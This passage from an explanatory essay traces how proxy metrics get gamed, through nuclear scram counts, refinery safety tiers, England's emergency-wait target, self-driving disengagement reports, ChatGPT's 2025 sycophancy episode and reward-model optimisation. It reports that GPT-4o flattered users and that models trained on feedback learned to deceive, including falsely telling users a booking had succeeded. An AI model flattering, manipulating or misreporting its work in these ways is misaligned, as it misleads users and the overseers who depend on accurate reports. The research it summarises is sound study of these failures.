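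INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC plant assessments and found that 37 mentioned unplanned automatic scrams. Pate also reported that in several events since early 1988, operators had been slow to start a manual scram when conditions called for one. He conceded that these delays "cannot be directly attributed to NRC pressure on operators", but added that the NRC had emphasised scrams at most of the plants concerned. This is weak evidence that the emphasis caused the delays, because most of the assessments INPO reviewed mentioned scrams. We would expect to find such comments at most plants with slow operators even if the comments had no effect.

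INPO collected scram counts itself and encouraged plants to set goals for automatic scrams, which had fallen by a factor of 3.5 per reactor between 1980 and 1988. It mostly discussed these goals with senior executives so that operators would feel less pressure. It wanted plant managers to control the goals, so it had an interest in keeping the regulator out, though that doesn't make the worry unreasonable.

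The NRC (1989) replied that it knew of no case in which a plant had acted unsafely because of the regulator's indicators. At that time it left manual scrams out of its indicator so that operators would not hesitate to start one. This created a different loophole, because an operator who saw an automatic scram coming could keep the disturbance out of the count by starting a manual scram first. The reactor would shut down no later than before. The NRC had seen only one possible instance of this.

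The NRC still investigated manual scrams individually, and cited the Salem 1 reactor to explain why. In February 1983, operators shut the reactor down by hand because a steam generator was low on water. The investigation found that the automatic system had failed to shut it down, and had also failed three days earlier. The plant had missed the earlier failure because it had not properly reviewed another manual scram. A count of automatic scrams would not have revealed either failure, because the system had not triggered a scram on either day.

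The same letters contain better evidence of people manipulating a different count, the maintenance backlog. At one plant, NRC regional staff had pressed for a smaller backlog. According to Pate, workers then became reluctant to file repair requests, and INPO's evaluators found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they identified were missing from the system. The NRC called the plant's reaction inappropriate, but its own staff had independently concluded that plants were manipulating such measures, especially where someone had set goals and compared plants.

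### A pilot test that could not settle the question

In April 2000 the NRC launched a new oversight programme whose scram indicator included manual scrams. A few weeks earlier the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, had asked it to leave them out. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows that the request surprised some commissioners. Edward McGaffigan and others agreed to launch the programme unchanged and review the matter later. Jeffrey Merrifield had raised the subject with many plant managers over the previous year, and none had mentioned unintended consequences. That is only modest reassurance, since operators are the ones who might hesitate to scram manually, and their managers might not know.

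The industry proposed a replacement that would count any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, whatever the method, if the reactor went from critical to shut down within 15 minutes. Operators could then no longer avoid the count by using another quick method instead of a scram. However, the replacement would still count manual scrams and would leave out shutdowns that took longer than 15 minutes.

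Thirteen plants volunteered for a six-month pilot from October 2000, in which they reported both measures. The NRC (2002) reported that both measures counted the same eight scrams. Its staff then reviewed the 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 before the pilot, and judged that the replacement would probably have missed 13 (14 per cent). A simple clarification of the rules would have allowed the replacement to count six of these. The NRC and the industry tried but failed to find a simple clarification that would cover the other seven.

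The perfect match in the pilot is consistent with this, since a measure that misses 14 per cent of scrams at random has about a 30 per cent chance of catching all of the next eight. The NRC kept the old count because it concluded that the replacement would lose information without resolving the worry about operators.

The pilot could not have shown whether operators would hesitate less. The NRC kept judging the volunteers by the old indicator and set no thresholds for the new one, so a manual scram had the same consequences as before. Detecting hesitation would require measuring how long operators take to shut down once conditions call for it, and comparing periods or plants with different amounts of pressure to avoid scrams. None of these documents reports such a comparison. They record a fear that counting scrams would make operators hesitate, but nobody in them had observed this effect.

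### Fewer scrams as a reason for fewer inspections

The NRC separately counts scrams with complications, in which further problems make the shutdown harder to manage. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) sets out an April 2026 NEI proposal to drop this indicator. The main count already includes every complicated scram, and inspectors follow up every unplanned scram. The threshold is not based on calculated risk. Plants have also found the definition hard to apply, and four of the eight formal questions they have submitted about indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

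The proposal is about duplication rather than hesitation. Every scram in the smaller count is already in the larger one, but the smaller count shows how many had complications. A reactor with two routine scrams and a reactor with two complicated ones get the same main score if their critical hours are equal. NEI's stronger argument is that inspectors would learn about the complications without the indicator. If so, removing it would mainly affect outsiders who look at the scores but don't read inspection reports.

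The main scram count has also become part of the case for less inspection. In February 2026 King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, asked the commissioners to approve changes that, with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. King based the case partly on reactors having averaged roughly half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the programme's first five years. The commissioners voted for the reduced programme on 25 March, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

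NRC staff chose scrams partly because the data are "objective and generally not subject to interpretation". People rarely disagree about whether a scram happened, but they can disagree about why there are fewer. Plants may be running better, or operators may be keeping reactors running through disturbances that would once have led them to shut down. The number of events a year that the NRC classes as possible precursors of a serious accident has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, which supports the first explanation. If operators were often waiting dangerously long, some of those delays should have become precursors. The two counts overlap, though, because a precursor can begin with a scram.

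The staff also recommended abolishing the separate procedure for verifying the indicators that plants report, and moving its important parts into other inspections. They had found few problems by using it, and hardly any that changed how the NRC treated a plant. Less checking gives plants more opportunity to misreport, but the cut in inspections gives them little extra reason to do so, because it applies to all plants and no single plant could have earned it by reporting fewer scrams.

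### Demands on safety systems in the oil industry

Refineries and petrochemical plants also have systems that intervene when a process leaves its safe range, but their industry standard treats these interventions differently. It dates from an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that BP and the wider industry had been tracking slips, trips and falls instead of warning signs of a catastrophe. At the board's request, the American Petroleum Institute (API) developed a standard called RP 754, which API (2012) described to the board as having four tiers:

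| Tier | What it counts | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with more serious consequences | Public reporting and comparison |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | Public reporting and comparison |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, including demands on them | Learning within a site or company |
| 4 | How well people follow safety procedures, such as completing training on time | Learning within a site or company |

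A demand on a safety system is the nearest equivalent of a scram, and it belongs in Tier 3. The first edition of API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010) reserves Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at individual sites. The fourth edition, which API (2026) announced in August, does the same. Companies must still collect data for all four tiers, and each site must report its own data to its employees every year.

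API's reason for this is that plants differ so much in their processes and protective equipment that it did not think one definition of a Tier 3 event would suit them all. Although that reason is unrelated to Goodhart's law, the arrangement removes one incentive to hide demands or prevent justified ones, because regulators and newspapers can't easily rank sites by them. A site manager can still tie a bonus to the same number.

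The board saw a cost in this. In the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, it objected that counts without standard definitions are useful only within a site, so they can't do much to improve the industry or inform the people living nearby. The public counts have the opposite weakness. They are comparable, but the board thought the events were probably too rare to say much about one site. The standard expresses them as a rate:

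rate = events × 200,000 / hours worked

A refinery with 1,000 full-time workers accumulates about two million work hours a year. One release in that time gives it a rate of 0.1, and a second doubles it to 0.2. Counting demands on safety systems would usually provide more data, but only to people inside the refinery.

The board also wanted stronger protection for employees who report near misses. Keeping a count internal doesn't protect them, since a worker may fear their own manager more than a regulator. Neither API nor the board offered evidence on whether staff record demands more honestly when the numbers stay on site.

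### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In 1975, the year of Goodhart's remark about money, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a collection of cases in which organisations do this. One case closely resembles the company that counts user corrections. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, so it tracked returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but many who were overpaid kept quiet. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

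The staff could reduce complaints by overpaying, so a low count didn't mean their payments were accurate. Kerr thought that managers often make this mistake because they want a simple, objective criterion, and because some behaviour is much easier to see than the rest. He also allowed that some managers get exactly what they want and only claim to hope for something else. His cases illustrate the problem well, but they don't show when rewarding a measurable task will do more harm than good.

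In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The worker would do some useful work even without a bonus. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a larger bonus for one means the worker gives up more by spending effort on the others.

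Here is a simplified example. A support agent can put effort m into answering quickly, which the company measures, and effort u into checking answers, which it doesn't. The agent gets satisfaction worth 6 from each unit of either and a bonus of w for each unit of m. The effort costs the agent:

(m² + u²)/2 + mu/2

The final term makes the tasks compete, because the more the agent does of one, the more tiring each extra unit of the other becomes. The agent increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

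6 + w = m + u/2

6 = u + m/2

Solving these gives m = 4 + 4w/3 and u = 4 − 2w/3. Each extra unit of bonus buys more speed and less checking. Whether quality improves depends on how it is related to the two kinds of effort:

| Bonus (w) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on speed (m) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Effort on checking (u) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality if both matter equally (m + u) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
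| Quality if a good answer needs both (m × u) | 16 | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Quality if checking matters three times as much (m + 3u) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 |

The agent behaves the same way in all three cases below and never cheats. If both tasks matter equally, the company gains from every increase in the bonus. If a good answer needs both tasks, a small bonus helps and a large one destroys all the value. If checking matters three times as much as the other task, even the smallest bonus does harm.

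The result also depends on how the tasks interact. Without the final term in the cost of effort, the bonus would leave checking unchanged. If that term were negative, so that doing one task made the other easier, the bonus would increase both. At the other extreme, where the agent cares only about total effort, any bonus for speed, however small, would end checking.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to offer a weak bonus or none at all, even for a task it can measure perfectly, if an important task that it can't measure competes with it. Another option is to divide the work between people. One employee could earn a bonus for measurable work while another, on a fixed salary, does the rest. (My example leaves out the cost of the bonus and random errors in the measure, both of which matter in their full model.)

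Counting manual scrams creates a stronger conflict than the one in the example. The speed bonus does not reward the agent for checking, whereas the scram indicator directly penalises the operator's cautious act. The indicator also rewards useful work, because a plant that prevents disturbances will have fewer scrams. The overall effect depends on whether plants respond mainly by preventing disturbances or by tolerating them for longer.

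### A hospital target that people gamed and that probably saved lives

England's four-hour target for emergency departments is a good test of these arguments, because hospitals had strong incentives to meet it and researchers could check deaths separately. From 2004 the government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the figure to 95 per cent in 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that some managers lost their jobs over poor waiting times. It also reports that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, when the average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140.

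Hospitals had started preparing earlier, and reported waits improved quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) cites official figures showing that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood compared reported performance under several health targets with what auditors, inspectors and surveys had found, but did not run an experiment.

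Bevan and Hood found plenty of gaming in English health care. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency department waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of dealing with them in time. Under a separate target, ambulances had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

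Gruber and colleagues tried to find out whether the target made patients better off. They could not compare hospitals with and without it, because it applied to all of England at once, and there were no systematic records of individual waits from before it began. Instead, they used what economists call a bunching method, based on a very large spike in the distribution of waits at four hours. Suppose the rest of the distribution suggests that, without a target, about 100 patients would leave in every ten-minute interval around that point. If 300 leave in the last ten minutes before four hours and far fewer leave just afterwards, about 200 would otherwise have waited longer.

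They could not simply compare deaths on either side of the four-hour mark, because staff might have chosen which patients to hurry. So they assumed that the hurried patients were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer, and calculated what the death rate would have been if the target had only changed the mix of patients on each side. They attributed the remaining difference to the target's effect on care. These are their main estimates for patients whose waits the target affected:

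| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Time in the department, patients moved from after four hours to before | 59 minutes shorter on average |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14% lower |
| Deaths within a year | 3% lower |

The target also distorted medical decisions, as critics had feared. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards instead of sending them home. Gruber and colleagues describe many of the extra admissions as placeholders to meet the target, because these patients used little hospital care once admitted. The extra admissions raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

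This leaves shorter waits and extra admissions as possible explanations for the lower death rate. Gruber and colleagues first compared more severe cases with less severe ones. The target's effect on waits differed between the two groups and its effect on deaths differed strongly, but its effect on admissions did not differ. They then compared times when the wards were full with times when they were emptier. The effect on admissions differed, but the effects on waits and deaths were about the same. The reduction in deaths therefore varied with the effect on waits rather than the effect on admissions. It was also concentrated in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment. In their summary for VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues caution that these comparisons are not causal, so the explanation is less certain than the finding that fewer patients died.

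The hurried patients resembled the others on the characteristics in the hospital records, but doctors may have hurried people who looked likelier to recover in ways that nobody recorded, which would weaken that finding. The method also leaves out the effect of the computers and staff that hospitals had introduced to monitor waits, so it doesn't measure the effect of the whole policy. It can't show what happened to patients in ambulances outside before the hospital recorded their arrival.

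Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Open Forum reports that a study of 16 Australian hospitals before and after similar four-hour rules found less overcrowding, but could not establish whether fewer patients died within 30 days. In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) opposed a plan to abolish the target in England. Black cited an analysis of two years of complete national records, in which waits much longer than four hours increased deaths among patients who needed admission. The analysis supports the idea that waiting is itself dangerous, but doesn't show that four hours is the best limit.

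If waiting does kill people, the target could help despite the gaming, because shortening a wait removes a danger to the patient. Even the placeholder admissions, which wasted money, moved sick people out of a crowded department sooner, though gaming that left patients in ambulances shortened only the recorded wait. In the trial of heart drugs, by contrast, suppressing extra heartbeats did nothing to repair the damaged heart that had probably caused them.

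The target also pushed hospitals to work on speed, which they had probably been neglecting. Nobody paid emergency departments directly for shorter waits, and one nurse recalled patients spending 12 hours on trolleys before the target existed. In terms of the support agent example, hospitals were putting little effort into speed even though it mattered a great deal, so moving some effort towards it could improve care even if other tasks suffered.

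The company with the refund assistant could look for a target with the same advantage, such as the time between a customer's first request for a refund and the arrival of the money. Customers are worse off for every extra day they wait, so shortening that time would help them directly. Reducing the number of times the gate fires does not directly help them when the firings are justified. A customer is better off if the gate blocks a false answer about refunds, just as the public is safer if an operator shuts down a reactor that needs it.

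## When fewer corrections or more approval becomes the aim

A safety driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving test car is correcting it, much as a customer corrects the refund assistant. From 2014, California required companies that tested such cars on its public roads to report these takeovers every year as "disengagements", a term that also covered occasions when the software gave up control by itself. The definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covers a failure of the technology and any takeover that "the safe operation of the vehicle" requires. Companies therefore had to judge whether safety had required each takeover.

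According to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a press release from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The press used them to rank companies anyway, because developers were secretive and there was little else to go by. A company's next round of funding might depend on its rank, so the takeover rate became a target even though the state had attached no reward to it.

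### Koopman's argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, argued against judging the cars by how often their drivers take over in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020). The measure's appeal rests on a simple model in which drivers take over less often as the technology matures, until the rate reaches zero and the company can remove the driver. The model works only if the roads, drivers and reporting rules stay the same.

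The easiest way for a company to report fewer takeovers is to change the roads it drives on. Koopman contrasts driving round an empty block at four in the morning with crossing Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 100 miles in the city and one per 1,000 miles on freeways. If the company drives 5,000 miles of each, it reports 55 takeovers. If it drives 1,000 city miles and 9,000 freeway miles, it reports 19, a drop of 65 per cent with the same car.

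Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, on a similar tactic. A company that wanted to look better could log easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing in other states, which the reports left out. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving car company Cruise, believed the measure was already causing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places. Vogt was well placed to know, but he also had a motive to discredit a measure people used to judge Cruise.

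A company can also change which takeovers it reports. It makes sense to leave out planned ones, such as the takeover at the end of a day's testing. But Koopman gives a hypothetical example of a company that reports a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would otherwise have hit something. If a driver takes over near a pedestrian and the simulation shows that the car would have missed by 10 or 20 feet, leaving out the takeover is reasonable. But the same rule lets the company leave it out when the car was driving badly and would have missed by only an inch.

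The most dangerous way to lower the rate is to have drivers wait longer before taking over. In another of Koopman's hypothetical examples, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The driver knows that the company wants good numbers, sees no other traffic and lets the car continue. Nobody gets hurt, and there is no takeover to report.

The driver decides which worrying moments become takeovers, and a driver who waits longer takes over in fewer of them. Suppose a driver faces 50 such moments. In 48 of them the car would recover by itself, and in two it would hit something, but the driver can't tell which are which. A cautious driver takes over in all 50. A driver whose manager has asked for more patience takes over in 15, including one of the two dangerous ones. Reported takeovers fall by 70 per cent, and the car crashes once. The count leaves out the event that matters most for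 safety, which is a takeover that should have happened and didn't.

The rate can also rise for good reasons. A company may start testing in the rain, or train its drivers to react sooner. Koopman would welcome the second change, but it would make the company look worse.

Koopman doesn't accuse anyone of doing these things on purpose, but suggests that people under competitive pressure might convince themselves that a borderline case was probably safe. Like the nuclear industry's worry about scrams, this is an argument from incentives, and neither Koopman nor the other critics measured how long drivers waited. The writer Brad Templeton thought the drivers were doing their job well, and points out in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that accidents in California's tests were extremely rare. That is some evidence against widespread, dangerous waiting, but a driver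 can wait too long many times without having an accident.

### What the takeover reports contained

Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed two years of these reports for the US Department of Transportation. Their figures show how little the totals reveal:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All reported disengagements | 8,216 | 6,562 |
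| Begun by the human driver | 7,279 (89%) | 5,495 (84%) |
| Reported by Apple | about 5,980 | 3,194 |
| Reported by all other companies | about 2,240 | 3,368 |

The total fell by 20 per cent because Apple's reports nearly halved, while everyone else's rose by half, so the fall doesn't show progress across the industry. Two companies also dominated the total in an earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise, with about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements reported between 2014 and 2018.

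Over the two years, humans began 86 per cent of the disengagements. Many did so out of caution, because they had been told to take over if they had any doubt. This is reassuring, since Koopman feared they would be told the opposite. But the 86 per cent also includes necessary takeovers, such as a driver stopping the car from hitting a bus, so it doesn't show that most were unnecessary. Khan and colleagues don't say how many were merely cautious, and the companies' explanations would be little help in working it out, because the companies repeated stock phrases so often that only about 4 per cent of the descriptions were distinct.

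Each company also used its own definition. Waymo, for instance, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and disregarded the takeover if the outcome would not have been bad. This was close to Koopman's hypothetical filter, though Waymo may have counted a one-inch miss as a bad outcome.

### Can companies game California's new counts?

On 28 April 2026 the department announced that it had adopted new rules, in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies no longer have to report disengagements. They must still report crashes and mileage, and these are the main new counts:

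| Count | What a company must report |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an "active travel lane", cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more |

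The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the change. Companies had argued that the old count was a poor proxy because drivers often take over for routine reasons that indicate no fault in the car, and the department agreed. The new rules also partly address Koopman's objection that the old count created bad incentives. A purely precautionary takeover no longer counts against a company, so the company has less reason to discourage one.

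Under the adopted text, the California DMV also requires companies to report every system failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened. A one-inch miss would therefore have to be reported, provided the company accepts that the system failed.

That judgement is the weak point. Suppose a car drifts towards a cyclist and the driver takes over at once. The company could report a system failure, or it could decide that the car was about to correct itself and the driver was being careful. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), told the department that the new term seemed "entirely subjective" and might be even more problematic than the old one. The department can ask for sensor data about a failure, but it may never learn of an event the company classified as caution.

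The driver who lets the car run a red light still has nothing to report, because the rule counts a failure only when the driver takes over. In Koopman's example the street is empty, so no police officer is there to issue a notice of the violation.

Companies could also lower the number of immobilisations without improving their cars. SFMTA warned that a car might block a street for half an hour while it waited for a remote assistant's advice, and that the company might not count this. The adopted definition covers cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, so a car that eventually moves off on a remote assistant's advice appears to fall outside it. A company that cared only about the count would keep sending advice instead of sending a person. SFMTA also asked the department to delete the word "active" so that companies could not decide which lanes were active, but the word is still there.

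A hard braking event resembles a gate firing. SFMTA said such events can illustrate "either excellent driving or unduly risky driving". A company can reduce them by teaching its cars to anticipate trouble, which would make the roads safer, but it could also tune the software to brake just below the threshold. From 35 mph, a car braking at 4.9 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop, while one braking at 8 needs about 15. A company would be foolish to apply such a limit in emergencies, because it must also report crashes, but the temptation is greater where a crash is unlikely. A company can also avoid the count altogether by testing on slower roads. SFMTA pointed out that virtually no roads in San Francisco except freeways have a limit of 35 mph or more.

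Companies can also still improve their failure rates by driving easy miles. SFMTA asked for mileage by county and large city, but the rules only require companies to report each vehicle's miles by permit type. Companies must give the coordinates of every system failure, but they don't have to say where they drove the rest of their miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate failures per city mile, which they would need to compare a company that tests downtown with one that tests on freeways.

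No one knows whether companies will exploit any of this. The new reporting requirements took effect only 120 days after the rules did, so there is little record to examine.

### How a ChatGPT update became sycophantic

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The new version's responses were noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

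OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the final stage of training, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and several reward signals rate each one. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers have to decide how much weight to give each signal.

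The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably increased the sycophancy further because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

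An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. A user describes a risky plan to leave their job. A frank response scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank response wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share drops to 60 per cent, the flattering response wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training now pushes the model towards flattery, even though both signals are as accurate as before. Because training repeats this comparison across a huge number of prompts, a small change in the weights can alter how the model responds in general.

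OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user approval. OpenAI also said that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

The company had checked the model in several ways before releasing it:

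| Check | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mostly concerned with malicious users | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some thought the behaviour felt "slightly" off |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

The trial was bound to be a weak check for flattery, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and how much people used the model. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will tend to show an improvement. The expert testers were using a different standard, so their unease was more informative than another favourable result from users would have been. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users,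 and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to release the model was less obviously wrong at the time. None of the testers had explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. If a company held back every model that someone found slightly odd, it would release very few. OpenAI's more avoidable mistake was having no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

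By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let some volunteers try new models early.

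In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with users who like an answer at first but regret it later. It is less likely to help with those who never discover that the advice was bad, or who come to depend on the flattery. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so training on it could teach a model to keep people pleased for longer.

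### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as booking travel and giving advice, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. A booking assistant, for instance, learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. The user is pleased when giving feedback and sees nothing to correct until later.

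Even if only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. This would be very hard to spot in an average approval score, because in a trial with 1,000 users only 20 would be manipulated, and they would tend to give high marks. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but in others led to subtler manipulation.

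The simulated users were themselves language models, and real people may be harder to fool or less predictable. The experiment also optimised for approval much more narrowly than OpenAI's training of GPT-4o, which combined user feedback with other rewards. It therefore shows what strong optimisation for approval can produce, but not how often commercial models behave this way.

### Pressure on the person and pressure on the response

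Pressure to reduce corrections suppresses some that people want to make. A safety driver whose manager wants fewer takeovers still notices that the car is too close to the pedestrian, but hesitates to act. Pressure to increase approval creates more of the invisible failures that Potts and Sudhof tried to count, because a user whom a model has flattered into a bad decision may never notice a failure.

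Both could happen at the company with the refund assistant. If staff check some of its drafts and their manager earns a bonus when they make few corrections, they will start to let doubtful drafts through. If the company instead trains the assistant on customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the assistant may learn to promise refunds that customers aren't entitled to, because customers like hearing such promises.

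In the first situation, the company can find out what is happening by asking its staff, if they feel safe answering honestly. Cars also keep recordings, so engineers can replay the moments when a driver did nothing. In the second situation, asking customers is less useful because the training has distorted their satisfaction. Someone has to compare the promises with the refund policy or check whether the money arrived.

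The damage may also last longer in the second situation. If the manager's bonus ends, the staff can go back to correcting drafts the next day, though their habits may take a while to change. But the assistant will keep making false promises after the company stops collecting thumb ratings, because training has changed the model. The company has to retrain it or, as OpenAI did, restore an older version.

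The two are not completely distinct. A car company could train its software to give a smooth ride, and passengers or safety drivers might then feel safe when they should be worried. A chatbot company could make its thumbs-down button hard to find. A team that sees corrections fall should consider both explanations.

### Why takeovers and thumbs are still worth collecting

These signals can be useful even if a high or low total is hard to interpret. Koopman allowed that disengagements might help with parts of the engineering process, and OpenAI still considers thumbs data often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". User feedback contributed to the sycophancy when it was used as a reward, but it was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it discovered the problem, so it may have helped to reveal it. OpenAI doesn't say how much thumbs, as opposed to written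 complaints, contributed to the discovery.

A field test near Munich gives a clearer picture of what takeovers can teach. In September 2025, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, ran a self-driving van for 236 kilometres over 26 rides. Humans took control 30 times. An expert then used the van's recordings to work out the main cause of each takeover:

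| Main cause | Takeovers |
|---|---|
| The van failed to perceive something correctly | 12 |
| The van planned badly or got stuck | 8 |
| Hardware failed | 3 |
| The van lost track of its own position | 1 |
| The safety driver was over-cautious | 6 |

Of the 30 takeovers, 24 followed a genuine fault, a precision of 80 per cent. The details were more useful than the total. In eight cases the van lost track of an object it had detected, and in one of these it began to accelerate towards a bus directly ahead. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a takeover. That success rate of 98.7 per cent, which might look excellent in a laboratory test, still meant four takeovers in 26 rides on the road, three of them because the van had misread a red light.

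Seegert and colleagues also graded takeovers by severity. Their scale has separate grades for a probable crash, a traffic violation, a safely stuck van, an unnecessary takeover, and a van that was misbehaving but would probably have recovered by itself. A company that filtered its reports by simulated crashes might discard these last cases, even though they reveal a real fault. The method is much more informative than a takeover rate, although the grades depend on the annotator's opinion, as the researchers acknowledge, and all the rides followed the same route of about 10 kilometres.

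The researchers suggest that the van could show the driver how confident it is, which might prevent some of the six unnecessary takeovers. This would lower the count and could make the driver's work easier, but a driver who trusts the van more might also react more slowly when it loses sight of a bus. To find out, the team would need to examine the moments when the driver did not intervene as well as the 30 when somebody did.

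## When an automated score is optimised

Few customers press a thumbs button, and no company can pay people to read millions of drafts. Developers therefore often train a *reward model*, a model that predicts which responses people would prefer, and use its score as a proxy. The company with the refund assistant could show its staff pairs of drafts and record which draft they choose. It would then train a judge to give each draft a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

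chance that staff prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises it to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent. Once trained, the judge can score any number of drafts that nobody has read, so it allows far more optimisation pressure than customer ratings do.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

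The simplest way to use the judge is *best-of-n sampling*. The assistant writes n drafts, the judge scores them, and the company sends the one with the highest score. This leaves the assistant unchanged, whereas *reinforcement learning* trains it to give high-scoring responses more often.

Researchers measure how much optimisation has taken place by how far the mix of responses has moved from the original. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each response the optimised system gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that response has become, then average over all such responses. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. For best-of-n sampling the formula is:

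divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Choosing the best of 4 drafts gives 0.64 nats, and choosing the best of 64 gives 3.17.

The formula comes from how best-of-n sampling changes the probability of each draft. If a draft scores higher than a share u of all possible drafts, best-of-n sampling makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it would be in a single random draw. With n = 4, a draft at the very top becomes four times as likely and one in the middle becomes half as likely. The logarithm of n × uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Among the drafts that win, log u averages −1/n, so the whole expression averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

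This derivation assumes that ties never happen. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if an assistant always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives 0.64.

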